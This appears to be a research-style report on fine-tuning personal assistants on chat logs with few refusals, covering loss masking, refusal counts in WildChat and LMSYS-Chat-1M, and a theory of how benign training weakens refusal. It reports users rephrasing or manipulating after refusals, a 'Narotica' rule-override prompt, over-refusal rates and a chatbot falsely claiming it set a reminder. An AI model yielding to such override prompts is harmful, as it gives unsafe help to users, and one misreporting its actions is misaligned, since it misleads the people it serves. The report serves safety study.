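# Training personal assistants on chat logs that contain almost no refusals

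## How a chat log becomes training data

A personal assistant is a language model that serves one user over a long time. The company that runs it can adapt it to that user by training it further on their past conversations, which makes it more likely to reply as the assistant did at each point in those chats. Refusals are rare in ordinary chats, and some logs contain none. Training on such a log rewards the model thousands of times for answering and almost never for refusing, so it may then comply with requests it used to refuse, such as one for help making a weapon.

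The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which only predicts text. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook. Further training makes the model answer questions, and developers usually also teach it to refuse harmful requests. The personal assistant is made from this safety-trained chat model, which is called the "starting model" here before it is trained on a user's log. An experiment that begins from a starting model measures whether refusal survives further training, whereas one that begins from a base model measures whether refusal develops, since a base model hasn't been taught to refuse.

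### Why train on the log at all

A provider can make use of old conversations without any training. It can paste them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies, or keep them in a separate memory store and fetch the relevant entries when they seem useful. The prompt alone goes some way. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark*, gave models a Reddit user's earlier discussions and asked them to write that user's next message; scores rose by 35.1% over prompts without the history. (Writing as the user is a different job from assisting the user, so the figure carries over only loosely.)

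*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) compares keeping experience in a prompt, in a memory store and in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A prompt has limited room, and performance can drop as it fills up. A memory store keeps records separate, so people can correct or delete each one, but stale and conflicting entries pile up and retrieval gets noisier. Training puts the experience into the weights, so the model can use it without looking anything up and may apply it to cases that the log never contained. This suits stable habits such as a preferred tone. But it is hard to find, delete or undo a single lesson in the weights, and repeated updates can damage unrelated abilities. Any tendency the starting model has to refuse is also in its weights, so training can damage that too.

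A provider with many users would probably train an adapter for each one instead of storing a full copy of the model. An adapter is a small set of added weights for one user or task, trained while the main weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An attached adapter takes part in computing every reply, so it can weaken refusal even though the main weights don't change. The provider can easily undo this by removing the adapter, which restores the starting model.

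Imitating the logged replies is only one way to learn from a log. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead use the user's next message as evidence of how good a reply was. Imitation is simpler. It needs neither a second reply for comparison nor a reward model (a model that scores replies), and it treats every logged reply as good.

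### Inputs, targets and the loss

The standard way to train a model to imitate text is supervised fine-tuning, further training that raises the probability of given texts, called targets. With a chat log, the input is the conversation so far and the target is the assistant's next reply in the log. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes the same division into prompts, which may include the conversation history, and completions. In OpenAI's *How to fine-tune chat models*, the last message is likewise the completion and everything before it is the prompt.

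A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how improbable the target was. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) writes it out in the form that chat training commonly uses:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 if the token at position $t$ counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a target has three tokens, all counted, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the loss is $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02. If the first token's probability were 0.01 instead, the loss would be about 4.93. Training adjusts the weights in small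 steps to lower the loss, which can fall much further on a target to which the model gave a low probability than on one it would have written anyway.

The mask normally excludes the user's words from the loss. As *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes, the training code gives every position before the assistant's reply the label −100, which the loss ignores. The model still reads those words as input but isn't trained to write them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) instead applied the loss to the user's turns in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with ChatGPT, and produced a model that imitates users.

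Most conversations contain several assistant replies. RLHF Book describes two conventions for training on them, one in which every reply counts towards the loss and one in which only the last does. Under the second, a trainer can still "unroll" a conversation of $N$ turns into $N$ examples, each ending one reply later than the one before. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that uses both. The variant that answers directly is trained with a loss on every assistant turn, while the variant that reasons first is trained on up to five examples per conversation, each with a different reply as its target. For plain chat without hidden reasoning, *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) shows that a trainer can process the turns separately or all in one pass with a suitable mask.

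The choice of which replies to train on can determine whether a refusal becomes a training target. If a trainer uses only the last reply in each conversation, rather than unrolling the conversation into one example per reply, every refusal followed by another reply drops out of the targets, even if nobody filtered the data.

### Kinds of refusal, and how tests count them

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into those that cite a lack of ability, those that cite the system's rules, those that call the request wrong, and those that give no reason. Two broader categories are enough for discussing safety. In a capability refusal, the model says it lacks the ability or information to help. In a policy refusal, the model declines because it judges the request harmful or not allowed, whether it cites a rule or an ethical objection.

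In a chat log, a statement that the assistant is unable to do something can look like a refusal to do something harmful. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to" in 450 WildChat programming conversations labelled for users' mistaken ideas about the assistant. At least one such phrase appeared in 138 of them. A log can therefore contain many of these phrases without any example of the assistant declining a harmful request.

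OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that training data can cause over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. If 60% of the replies in the data say "I cannot answer this" and only 5% should, the model will probably refuse too often. A personal log has the opposite class imbalance, with far more answers than refusals. The warning doesn't establish that a model trained on such a log will refuse too seldom, because it is a rule of thumb given without an experiment, and the log may contain few refusals just because the user seldom asks for anything that calls for one.

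Most safety tests report one of two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse or, under some judges, the share it answers harmfully. If a model refuses 470 of 500 such requests, its rate is 6% under the first definition but may be lower under the second, because some of the other 30 replies may be evasive or useless. The harmfulness score is a judge model's mean rating of the replies, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full harmful help. A model that gives half-harmful replies to every request can have the same mean score of 3 as a rather different model that refuses half the requests and helps fully with the rest.

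Both numbers also depend on how the judge defines a refusal. Li and colleagues classify a reply by what it provides, because models sometimes say they refuse and then do the task. Neither number can show over-refusal, since a model that declines every request gets a perfect attack success rate of zero.

### A log of three exchanges

In a short invented log, a user asks for a polite email to her landlord about a broken front-door lock, and the assistant writes it. She then asks how to pick the lock, and the assistant declines. She says that she lives there, is locked out and cannot get a locksmith before morning, and asks again. This time the assistant explains how.

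Three exchanges make three training pairs:

- The request for the email is the input; the email is the target.
- The email exchange and the bare question about the lock are the input; the refusal is the target.
- Everything up to and including the explained request is the input; the instructions are the target.

Each input contains all of the previous one. Kleine Buening and colleagues split conversations the same way, but also attach the user's next message to each piece.

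If the trainer keeps both replies about the lock, the second pair makes the model more likely to decline the question when the user gives no reason, and the third makes it more likely to answer after the user gives one. The pairs fit that sensible distinction, but they also fit a worse rule, that the assistant should give way when a user asks twice. The three pairs don't determine which rule the model will learn.

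Real logs contain many examples that could teach the worse rule. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined what users wrote after a model refused a first message whose automatic moderation score showed some sign of risk. Of the non-empty follow-ups, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried manipulation, such as having the model play a persona. In one group of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the follow-ups were empty, and a spot check found that the model often responded to these by producing what it had just refused. A training pair from such a chat has a refusal and a blank message as its input and the refused content as its target, so it gives the model no sensible distinction to learn.

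Now suppose that the trainer drops the refusal. There are two ways to do this, and they leave different inputs for the last reply.

| What happens to the refusal | Input for the last reply | Targets | What the lock pairs encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Email exchange, refusal, explained request | Email, refusal, instructions | Declining the bare question; answering the explained one |
| Kept as input only | Email exchange, refusal, explained request | Email, instructions | Answering after a refusal and an explanation |
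| Whole exchange deleted | Email exchange, explained request | Email, instructions | Answering the explained request |

OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service, lets existing users do the middle version by giving an assistant message a weight of 0. The message stays in the conversation but is no longer a training target. This is arguably the oddest of the three versions, because all the model learns about refusals is what to write after one. In both versions that drop the refusal as a target, no remaining target supports declining the bare question. The model may still decline it, since it did so before being trained on this log.

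Keeping the refusal may also affect training less than its share of the replies would imply, because refusals tend to be short. Suppose the email has 200 tokens, the refusal 25 and the instructions 275. The refusal is one of three replies, but it supplies only 5% of the terms in the loss if every token counts equally. Averaging the loss within each reply first would give the refusal a third of the weight.

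### Three ways a refusal can be missing

A log without refusals can come about in three ways.

The user may never have asked for anything that calls for a refusal. Someone who wants recipes, spreadsheet formulas and help with emails will produce years of conversation in which the starting model would have given the same answers in substance, if not in the same words.

A chat log may also contain few refusals because they were deleted. Users delete chats that went nowhere, and a trainer who filters for helpful replies may discard refusals as failures. Providers also remove whole conversations for their content. Kireyev notes that the public release of WildChat leaves out material flagged by moderation, which a restricted version retains. Deleting every flagged conversation removes harmful answers along with the refusals, but the harmful answers remain if only the refusals are deleted.

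The third possibility is that the earlier assistant answered something that the starting model would tend to refuse, which makes the answer a conflicting target. This can happen whenever one model wrote the log and another trains on it, as in the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Olmo models on conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. Models differ in which prompts they refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3% of 100,000 WildChat prompts and Beam refused 2.3% of the same prompts, so GPT-OSS-120B refused at least roughly 2,000 prompts that Beam did not.

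Using the same model throughout does not fully remove the problem, because models generate text partly at random. Kireyev found that the chat model Vicuna-13b refused a request for a violent speech by a gangster in one conversation and fulfilled it in another. A log from the starting model can therefore contain answers to requests that the model would have refused on another attempt.

All three logs contain no refusals, but they train the model differently. In the recipe-and-spreadsheet log, no target answer contradicts the starting model's judgement. If refusal weakens there, it is a side effect of training on harmless text, and filtering cannot help because there are no harmful answers to remove. A log with conflicting targets directly trains the model to comply with requests it would have declined, so removing or rewriting those answers might work. If someone has deleted the refusals from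 a log, the provider may be able to restore them. Until it does, the rest of the log can resemble either of the other two. An experiment that fine-tunes a model on harmless answers is therefore relevant to the recipe-and-spreadsheet log, but it cannot show what conflicting targets would do.

Before training, a provider can partly check whether the log conflicts with the starting model's behavior by running the model several times on each logged request. If the model often refuses a request that the log answers, the logged answer conflicts with the model's current behavior. If the model never refuses any of the requests, either the user never asked for anything it would refuse or those exchanges are missing from the log, and the remaining exchanges usually won't show which.

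## Counts of refusals in real chat logs

Most published counts of refusals in everyday chat come from two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Refusals make up from under 1% to about 22% of the replies in them, depending on the model, the requests and how the researchers defined a refusal. Nobody seems to have published a count from the log of a real personal assistant.

### Where the conversations come from

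For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors did not need an account but were asked to agree that their chats could be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Later releases add conversations with newer models. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or general assistance, and 7% were about code.

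LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. They come from a public demonstration site that offered many models, and a good share of its visitors were there to test the models.

Neither group of users is typical. Zhao and colleagues think that many of their users worked in IT, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make on a site that required registration. Someone who uses a personal assistant through a named account probably makes fewer such requests, and so would see fewer refusals and fewer unsafe answers.

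### Two counts that disagree

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled 1,000 conversation turns from each of six groups, three from the LMSYS chat logs and three from WildChat. In each collection, one group had drawn praise from the user, one had drawn a complaint or correction, and one was random. They turned every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and found the cluster that contained the refusals. That cluster held about 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies.

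Kireyev instead used a language model to judge each reply separately in 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. The refusal rates were much higher, ranging from 6.3% for Vicuna-33b to 21.8% for Llama-2-13b-chat on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and from 1.9% for GPT-4.1 mini to 5.7% for GPT-4o mini on ordinary WildChat traffic.

| Model and collection | Replies that were refusals | Conversations whose first message showed some sign of risk | Share of those first messages that the model refused |
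|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat, LMSYS | 21.8% | 10.4% | 68.0% |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 9.5% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS | 8.0% | 10.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o, WildChat | 4.2% | 39.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, WildChat | 5.7% | 48.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, WildChat | 1.9% | 81.6% | 1.8% |

(Dividing Kireyev's count of refused first messages by the number of risky ones gives the last column.)

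Chance can't explain the gap between the two studies. With 25 refusals in a sample of 1,000 replies, the true rate is very likely between 1.7% and 3.7%. The choice of models doesn't explain the LMSYS gap either. Vicuna-13b wrote the replies in 54% of the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues used, and at Kireyev's rate of 9.5%, its refusals alone would have made up about 5% of all replies. The models do differ for WildChat, where Liu and colleagues had replies from the GPT models of 2023 and Kireyev's ordinary traffic dates from 2024 and 2025.

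The detection method is probably a large part of the answer. Stock refusals resemble one another, so they form a cluster, but a long technical reply that declines one part of a request may be grouped with other technical replies. A judge that reads each reply can catch such a partial refusal. Kireyev also excluded every conversation that didn't open in English, which may have raised or lowered the rate.

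Refusal counts also depend on which classifier labels the replies. Kireyev checked the main labels against those of a second classifier, WildGuard, and the two sets matched on 89% of first replies. Refusals are rare enough for the remaining 11% to matter. For GPT-4o mini on ordinary traffic, the main labels gave 978 refusals of risky first messages and WildGuard gave 339. A second WildChat pool contains only conversations with risky first messages. By the main labels, GPT-4o mini refused 13% of risky messages in ordinary traffic and 4% in the second pool. By WildGuard's labels, it refused between 4% and 5% in both, so the gap may come from the labels rather than the users.

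The judge also labelled 11.8% of replies from Llama-13b, the base model in Kireyev's panel, as refusals, although no one had trained it to refuse. Base models often give off-topic replies, and the judge may have counted some of these as refusals. In risky conversations, WildGuard labelled as refusals 28% of the replies that the main judge had labelled compliant. Refusal counts for weak models therefore include some bad answers.

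### Requests with some sign of risk

A refusal rate for a whole collection covers both requests that hardly any model would refuse and requests that many would. Kireyev therefore also looked at first messages that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for content such as sex, hate and violence. That threshold is so low that an exam question about the facial nerve exceeded it, with a score of 0.012. A request for "a python code to destroy world" scored about the same.

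Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of these messages, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 16% in a WildChat pool made up only of such messages.

The differences were also large among the messages with the highest scores, 0.571 and above. Claude Instant refused 85% of these and Llama-2-13b-chat refused 69%. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 refused only 11%, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. A log from the original GPT-4 could therefore contain many training targets that conflict with a stricter starting model's refusals. Not all of the original GPT-4's other replies, 89% of the total, were harmful, since the judge recorded only whether the model declined, and a reply that doesn't decline can still be mild.

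Even a single version of a model doesn't have a stable refusal rate. In the GPT-4 Turbo pool, the rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Every conversation used the same version of the model, and almost all used the same sampling settings, so most likely the users changed or they asked for different things. A provider that compares two users' logs should expect differences of this size even if both users talked to the same model.

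### Refusals for lack of ability

Neither study counts policy refusals separately from capability refusals. Only policy refusals show a model how to decline a harmful request, so the refusal rate in either study could overstate how many such examples a log contains.

Kireyev's numbers allow a rough estimate of how many refusals had little to do with risk. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky first messages, but only 10.4% of its conversations opened with one, so those refusals account for about 7 of the 21.8 percentage points in its overall refusal rate. The other two-thirds of its refusals must have come mostly from conversations whose first message the moderation tool rated as nearly free of risk. The same calculation puts this share at about three-quarters for Vicuna-13b but only about a seventh for GPT-4o. The estimate is rough because the overall rate includes later replies as well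 as first ones, and because the moderation tool can miss harmful requests that don't contain sexual, hateful or violent language. Still, it suggests that the older models often declined harmless requests, said they were unable to help, or both.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* is the source of the earlier figure on capability refusals, that 138 of 450 WildChat conversations (31%) contain phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers started with 11,429 conversations about Python and used a language model to find prompts that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, such as opening a link or running code. Human readers then checked the candidates. Because all 450 conversations were chosen for requests the chatbot couldn't carry out, 31% isn't the refusal rate for programming chats or for chat in general.

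The readers' rules probably raised the figure further. If someone asked for a chart and seemed content with a program that would draw one, the readers generally left the conversation out, so the sample lost many exchanges that needed no refusal. The phrases appeared in 63% of the conversations about pictures and other non-text output, but in only 25% of those about internet access, where the chatbot could more easily pretend to comply.

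The 138 conversations make up 1.2% of the 11,429. Users sent about 40,000 messages across all 11,429, so at least 0.3% of the replies contained such a phrase. If the same held across WildChat, statements of inability would be a sizeable part of the "under 1%" that Liu and colleagues found, and policy refusals would be even rarer than that figure suggests.

The wording of a refusal doesn't always show what kind of refusal it is. One user asked the chatbot to collect data from a website, and it refused, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. It actually couldn't do it because it had no internet access. Another user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one, though it had no way to set reminders. Nobody would count that reply as a refusal, but training on it teaches a personal assistant to claim it has done something it hasn't.

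Capability refusals also go out of date. The WildChat chatbot couldn't browse the web, and an assistant that can browse shouldn't learn from an old log to say that it can't. A provider may therefore want to remove old capability refusals while keeping policy refusals, but a search for "I cannot" doesn't distinguish between them.

These counts are hard to compare with the data developers use to teach refusal, because most of that data is proprietary. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) examines public datasets instead, both those used for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) and those that record which replies people prefer. One annotator labelled more than 8,600 examples using 16 categories, which cover refusals over what a model *should not* do and over what it *cannot* do. Because the researchers set out to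 collect refusals, the examples can show the mix of kinds but not how common refusals were in the original datasets. They therefore can't show whether a personal log with 1% refusals has a lower rate than a typical instruction-tuning set.

### What users do after a refusal

Users' reactions to refusals affect what ends up in the log. Kireyev measured one reaction, leaving the conversation, by using the randomness in how models reply. For example, a request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and wrote the episode once. Kireyev compared many near-identical prompts, some refused and some answered, to estimate how a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message.

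Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Simply comparing refused users with answered ones can exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points in the simple comparison and 3 points after adjustment.

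If a trainer trains on only the last reply of each conversation, the targets will include refusals where the user accepted the answer or left, but not refusals that the user got past.

Most users who stay after a refusal ask again, as the retry figures in the previous section show. People repeat or refine a request even more often after an ordinary answer, when 83% of the follow-ups that Kireyev examined did so. This may help to explain why Liu and colleagues found about the same share of refusals among replies that drew negative feedback as among random replies. Complaints made up 8% of the follow-ups to a refusal, against 1% after an answer, and attempts at manipulation were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

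Over a longer period, a clear refusal may stop people from asking. In the programming conversations, users at 18% of the IP addresses where someone assumed the chatbot had web access did so in more than one conversation, and these repeat users accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. Users at 62 addresses asked for pictures or other non-text output, and none of them made another such request. The chatbot also refused requests for pictures more often than any other kind. Users may have learned from the refusal, or they may have taken the request to another service. Either way, the log would contain one refusal where it might have contained several, while users kept making the requests that the chatbot answered with a plausible pretence.

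A provider that trains only on replies users liked could end up with a larger share of answers that comply with improper requests than the full log contains. Liu and colleagues scored user messages for toxicity, meaning abusive, sexual or threatening language, and found slightly higher scores for messages whose replies drew praise than for random messages. In the examples they read, they saw users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Some of the praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M was meant to encourage the model to go further.

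The automatic labels behind these comparisons are noisy. When Liu and colleagues tested their labeller on whole conversations, it chose correctly between praise, criticism and no feedback only 55% of the time. The finding about praise is based partly on their own reading of examples, for which they give no count.

### Unsafe answers in the same logs

WildChat users did ask for harmful things, so a lack of harmful requests wouldn't explain a low number of refusals in the log. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over every turn. At least one classifier flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's replies, and both flagged 2.50%. A manual check of turns that only one classifier had flagged found that most were toxic, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

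Toxic replies are more common in WildChat than refusals, going by Liu and colleagues' count of refusals, even if we include only the replies that both classifiers flagged as toxic. Toxic replies and refusals are about equally common if we instead use Kireyev's refusal rates for ordinary WildChat traffic, 1.9% to 5.7%, though those rates come from later models.

A toxic reply isn't necessarily a conflicting target. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the two classifiers, put 89% of the toxic user messages in its sexual category, and some starting models will write sexual fiction for adults. The classifiers also detect toxic language, not useful criminal advice, so a polite and accurate guide to tax fraud might pass both. Zhao and colleagues' figure shows that the log contains many replies a cautious provider wouldn't want a model to imitate, but it doesn't show how many of them a given starting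 model would refuse to write.

The rate of toxic replies also changed with the model. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies were toxic more often than the users' messages. The rate dropped sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's June 27 update. If an assistant's log spans several versions of a model, its answers could similarly be more permissive before some date than after it.

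### One user with 2,000 replies

Suppose a personal log has 2,000 assistant replies. If 1% are refusals, the log has 20. If 0.1% are, it has 2. And if each reply independently had the same chance of being a refusal, a log with no refusals at all would be almost impossible at 1% (about one chance in 500 million) but quite likely at 0.1%:

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

So at the lower rate, between one user in eight and one in seven would have no refusals to train on.

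Twenty refusals make up an even smaller share of the log when measured in tokens. The average reply in WildChat is about 441 tokens long. The median refusal in Kireyev's data was 349 characters (about 90 tokens) for GPT-4 Turbo and 62 characters (about 15 tokens) for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the 1,980 answers in the log are of average length, 20 refusals supply about 0.2% of the tokens that count towards the loss at GPT-4 Turbo's median length, and less than 0.04% at GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The same log would contain 50 to 130 toxic replies at WildChat's average rates.

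But individual users differ from the average. Suppose that one user in ten makes all the requests that get refused. At the same overall rate of 1%, each of those users' logs would contain 200 refusals, and the other nine logs in ten would contain none.

Requests for unsafe content do seem to be concentrated among a few users. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 copies in WildChat of a prompt called "Narotica", which tells the chatbot to ignore its rules and write explicit stories. Only 211 users had sent it, an average of about 18 times each, and 62% of the replies were toxic. Training an assistant on one of those users' logs would mean dealing with far more unsafe answers than WildChat's average suggests.

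Nobody seems to have published how refusals are distributed across users in either collection. Kireyev reports how many users each WildChat pool had, but not how often each user was refused. Someone could estimate this for WildChat from Kireyev's released refusal labels and the dataset's hashed IP addresses, but only roughly, since one person can have several addresses and several people can share one. The estimate would also be of little use for long logs, because WildChat averages about 13 replies per address, so very few of its users can have close to 2,000. The calculation is impossible for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the public release doesn't identify users at all.

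### When the assistant answers in part

All of these counts sort replies into refusals and everything else, which is harder to do with newer assistants. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model by judging whether its replies are safe and helpful, instead of teaching it to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. If asked how to pick a lock, a model trained this way might explain in general terms how locks work, leave out the steps for picking one, and suggest a locksmith.

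Whether that reply is a refusal depends on the definition. Von Recum and colleagues' definition includes it, because it covers replies that decline only part of a request. When several annotators label a reply, the researchers call it a refusal if the share who consider it one reaches a chosen threshold. If two out of four annotators consider the locksmith reply a refusal, it counts at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%. A search for "I cannot" would miss it. Kireyev suspects that such replies are why the two judges disagreed so badly about GPT-4o mini, where WildGuard labelled 82% of the supposed refusals as compliance.

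A log from such an assistant could contain almost no outright refusals but many targets in which the assistant held something back. Training on it might teach the model to keep holding back, while training on a log of full answers to the same requests would not. By a strict count, both logs would have the same number of refusals.

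## Theory of why training on answers could weaken refusal

The usual worry about a log with hardly any refusals is that the model will learn this low refusal rate and answer nearly everything. A small calculation shows that whether this class-imbalance argument holds depends mainly on how many fewer refusals the log contains than the starting model would have written, and less on how rare they are. Other explanations attribute weaker refusal to forgetting, to changes in the first few words of a reply, or to a broken link between recognising harm and refusing.

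### Pushes on one refusal logit

Suppose that the model makes a single decision about each request, to refuse or to answer, and refuses with probability $p$. It gets $p$ from a refusal logit $z$, a number that is positive when refusal is more likely than not:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the target is an answer, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the logit $z$ is $p$. When the target is a refusal, the loss is $-\ln p$ and the slope is $-(1-p)$. Training moves $z$ against the slope, so an answer lowers $z$ by $p$ and a refusal raises it by $1-p$, each multiplied by the learning rate (the size of a training step).

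Suppose that 1,980 of the 2,000 replies in the earlier log are answers to ordinary requests, each of which the starting model would refuse with probability 0.01. The other 20 replies are to requests it would each refuse with probability 0.9, and these replies are either all answers or all refusals.

| Targets | Number | $p$ | Total push on the refusal logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary requests | 1,980 | 0.01 | Down 19.8 |
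| Conflicting answers to the other requests | 20 | 0.9 | Down 18 |
| Refusals of the other requests | 20 | 0.9 | Up 2 |
| The same refusals, once $p$ has fallen to 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | Up 10 |

At the start of training, then, the ordinary answers lower the model's tendency to refuse about as strongly as the conflicting answers do, and ten times as strongly as the retained refusals raise it.

As $p$ falls during training, each answer pushes the refusal logit down less and each refusal pushes it up more. If training can only shift the logits of all requests by the same amount, then without refusals the logits keep falling, though ever more slowly. With the 20 refusals kept, they stop falling once the model refuses about 72% of the 20 difficult requests, down from 90%, and 0.3% of the ordinary ones. Refusals in 1% of the data are therefore enough to stop the decline, though only after a real loss.

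The 19.8 comes from the gap between the refusals in the log and the refusals that the model would have given. A model that refuses ordinary requests with probability 0.01 would have refused about 20 of those 1,980. If the log contained those 20 refusals, each would push up by 0.99 and the total would be roughly zero. The pushes also cancel on average in any unedited log that the starting model wrote, however few refusals it contains, so imbalance by itself doesn't weaken refusal.

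That makes the assumed 0.01 important, and it may be far too high. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports the probability that a safety-trained model gives to the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." The average log-probability over 658 prompts was −24.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 44 billion. A model can refuse in many other words, but even a million equally likely wordings would bring $p$ only to about 0.00002, and 1,980 turns with that $p$ would push refusal down by a total of 0.05.

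The same model gave the sentence an average log-probability of −8.4 on rewritten versions of those prompts. This made the sentence about ten million times more likely, but the model's replies still contained no detected refusal. Two logs that appear equally free of refusals could therefore weaken refusal by very different amounts. The kind of requests users make may matter much more than the number.

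### How far a push carries

The calculation has one shared logit, whereas a real network computes a separate refusal logit for each request from the same weights. A small training step on an answer to request $x$ changes the logit for another request $x'$ by roughly

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, p(x)\, K(x,x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K(x,x')$ is the dot product of the two logits' gradients, which measures how far a step on one request carries over to the other. For a refusal, $+(1-p(x))$ replaces $-p(x)$. The one-logit model sets $K$ to 1 for every pair. If steps on recipes carry over to requests about weapons at only a hundredth of that strength, the ordinary answers push the weapons logit down by 0.2 instead of 19.8, while 20 conflicting answers about weapons still push it down by 18. The imbalance then hardly matters, and the 20 conflicting answers matter a great deal.

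There is some evidence that refusal has a shared component. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. Its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful requests and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones. One shared logit would cut the odds of refusing by the same factor in both groups. The actual factors were 5.0 for the harmful requests and 3.1 for the harmless ones, which is fairly close for such a crude model. (The comparison is rough, because each rate averages over prompts with different probabilities.)

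But the class-imbalance argument can't easily explain why the odds fell at all. A chat model almost never refuses a school maths problem, so $p$ is close to zero on every example and training on the answers should barely affect the model's tendency to refuse. Something else must have lowered it. Heimann and Jacob also trained a small Llama model on two datasets with the same recipe. It still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after the maths problems, but only 49.6% after Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Since both datasets consist almost entirely of answers, the number of refusals in them can't explain the difference.

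The reverse experiment also suggests a shared component. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained adapters on about 700 refusals of harmful requests from a single category, with no answers included. The models became more likely to refuse in general, well beyond that category.

Carry-over can also depend on how the model first learned its skills. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that learned two simple copying tasks and then learned to refuse one of them. The models kept performing the task they were not meant to refuse if their original training had introduced one task earlier than the other, but they temporarily refused that task too if the training had been balanced.

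The form of the request also matters. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained models that take spoken input on harmless factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, and then tested them on spoken harmful requests. The attack success rate for Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on a quarter of the recordings, but fell to 2.1% after training on text transcripts of the same recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate rose from 0.2% to 9.4% with audio and to 16.4% with text. The questions and answers were identical in both forms, so the proportion of answers alone can't explain the harm.

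Roh and colleagues also selected the harmless recordings closest to harmful requests in an embedding space. A third model, Kimi-Audio, started at 4.6% and reached 5.4% after training on a random quarter of the data, or 87.1% after training on the quarter whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. A large $K$ for similar requests would produce this difference. But random samples gave erratic results, with 2.9% for half the data and 32.7% for three-quarters, so a single comparison between a random and a selected set is weak evidence.

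When most of the refusals in chat logs say that the assistant lacks an ability, it matters whether training on one kind of refusal carries over to other kinds. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared requests that a model should decline because it lacks information with closely matched requests that it should decline for safety or privacy reasons. One template asks for the phone number of either a person who doesn't exist or a real person whose privacy is at stake. They measured how the model's internal state shifts between each refused request and a similar request that it answers. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction.

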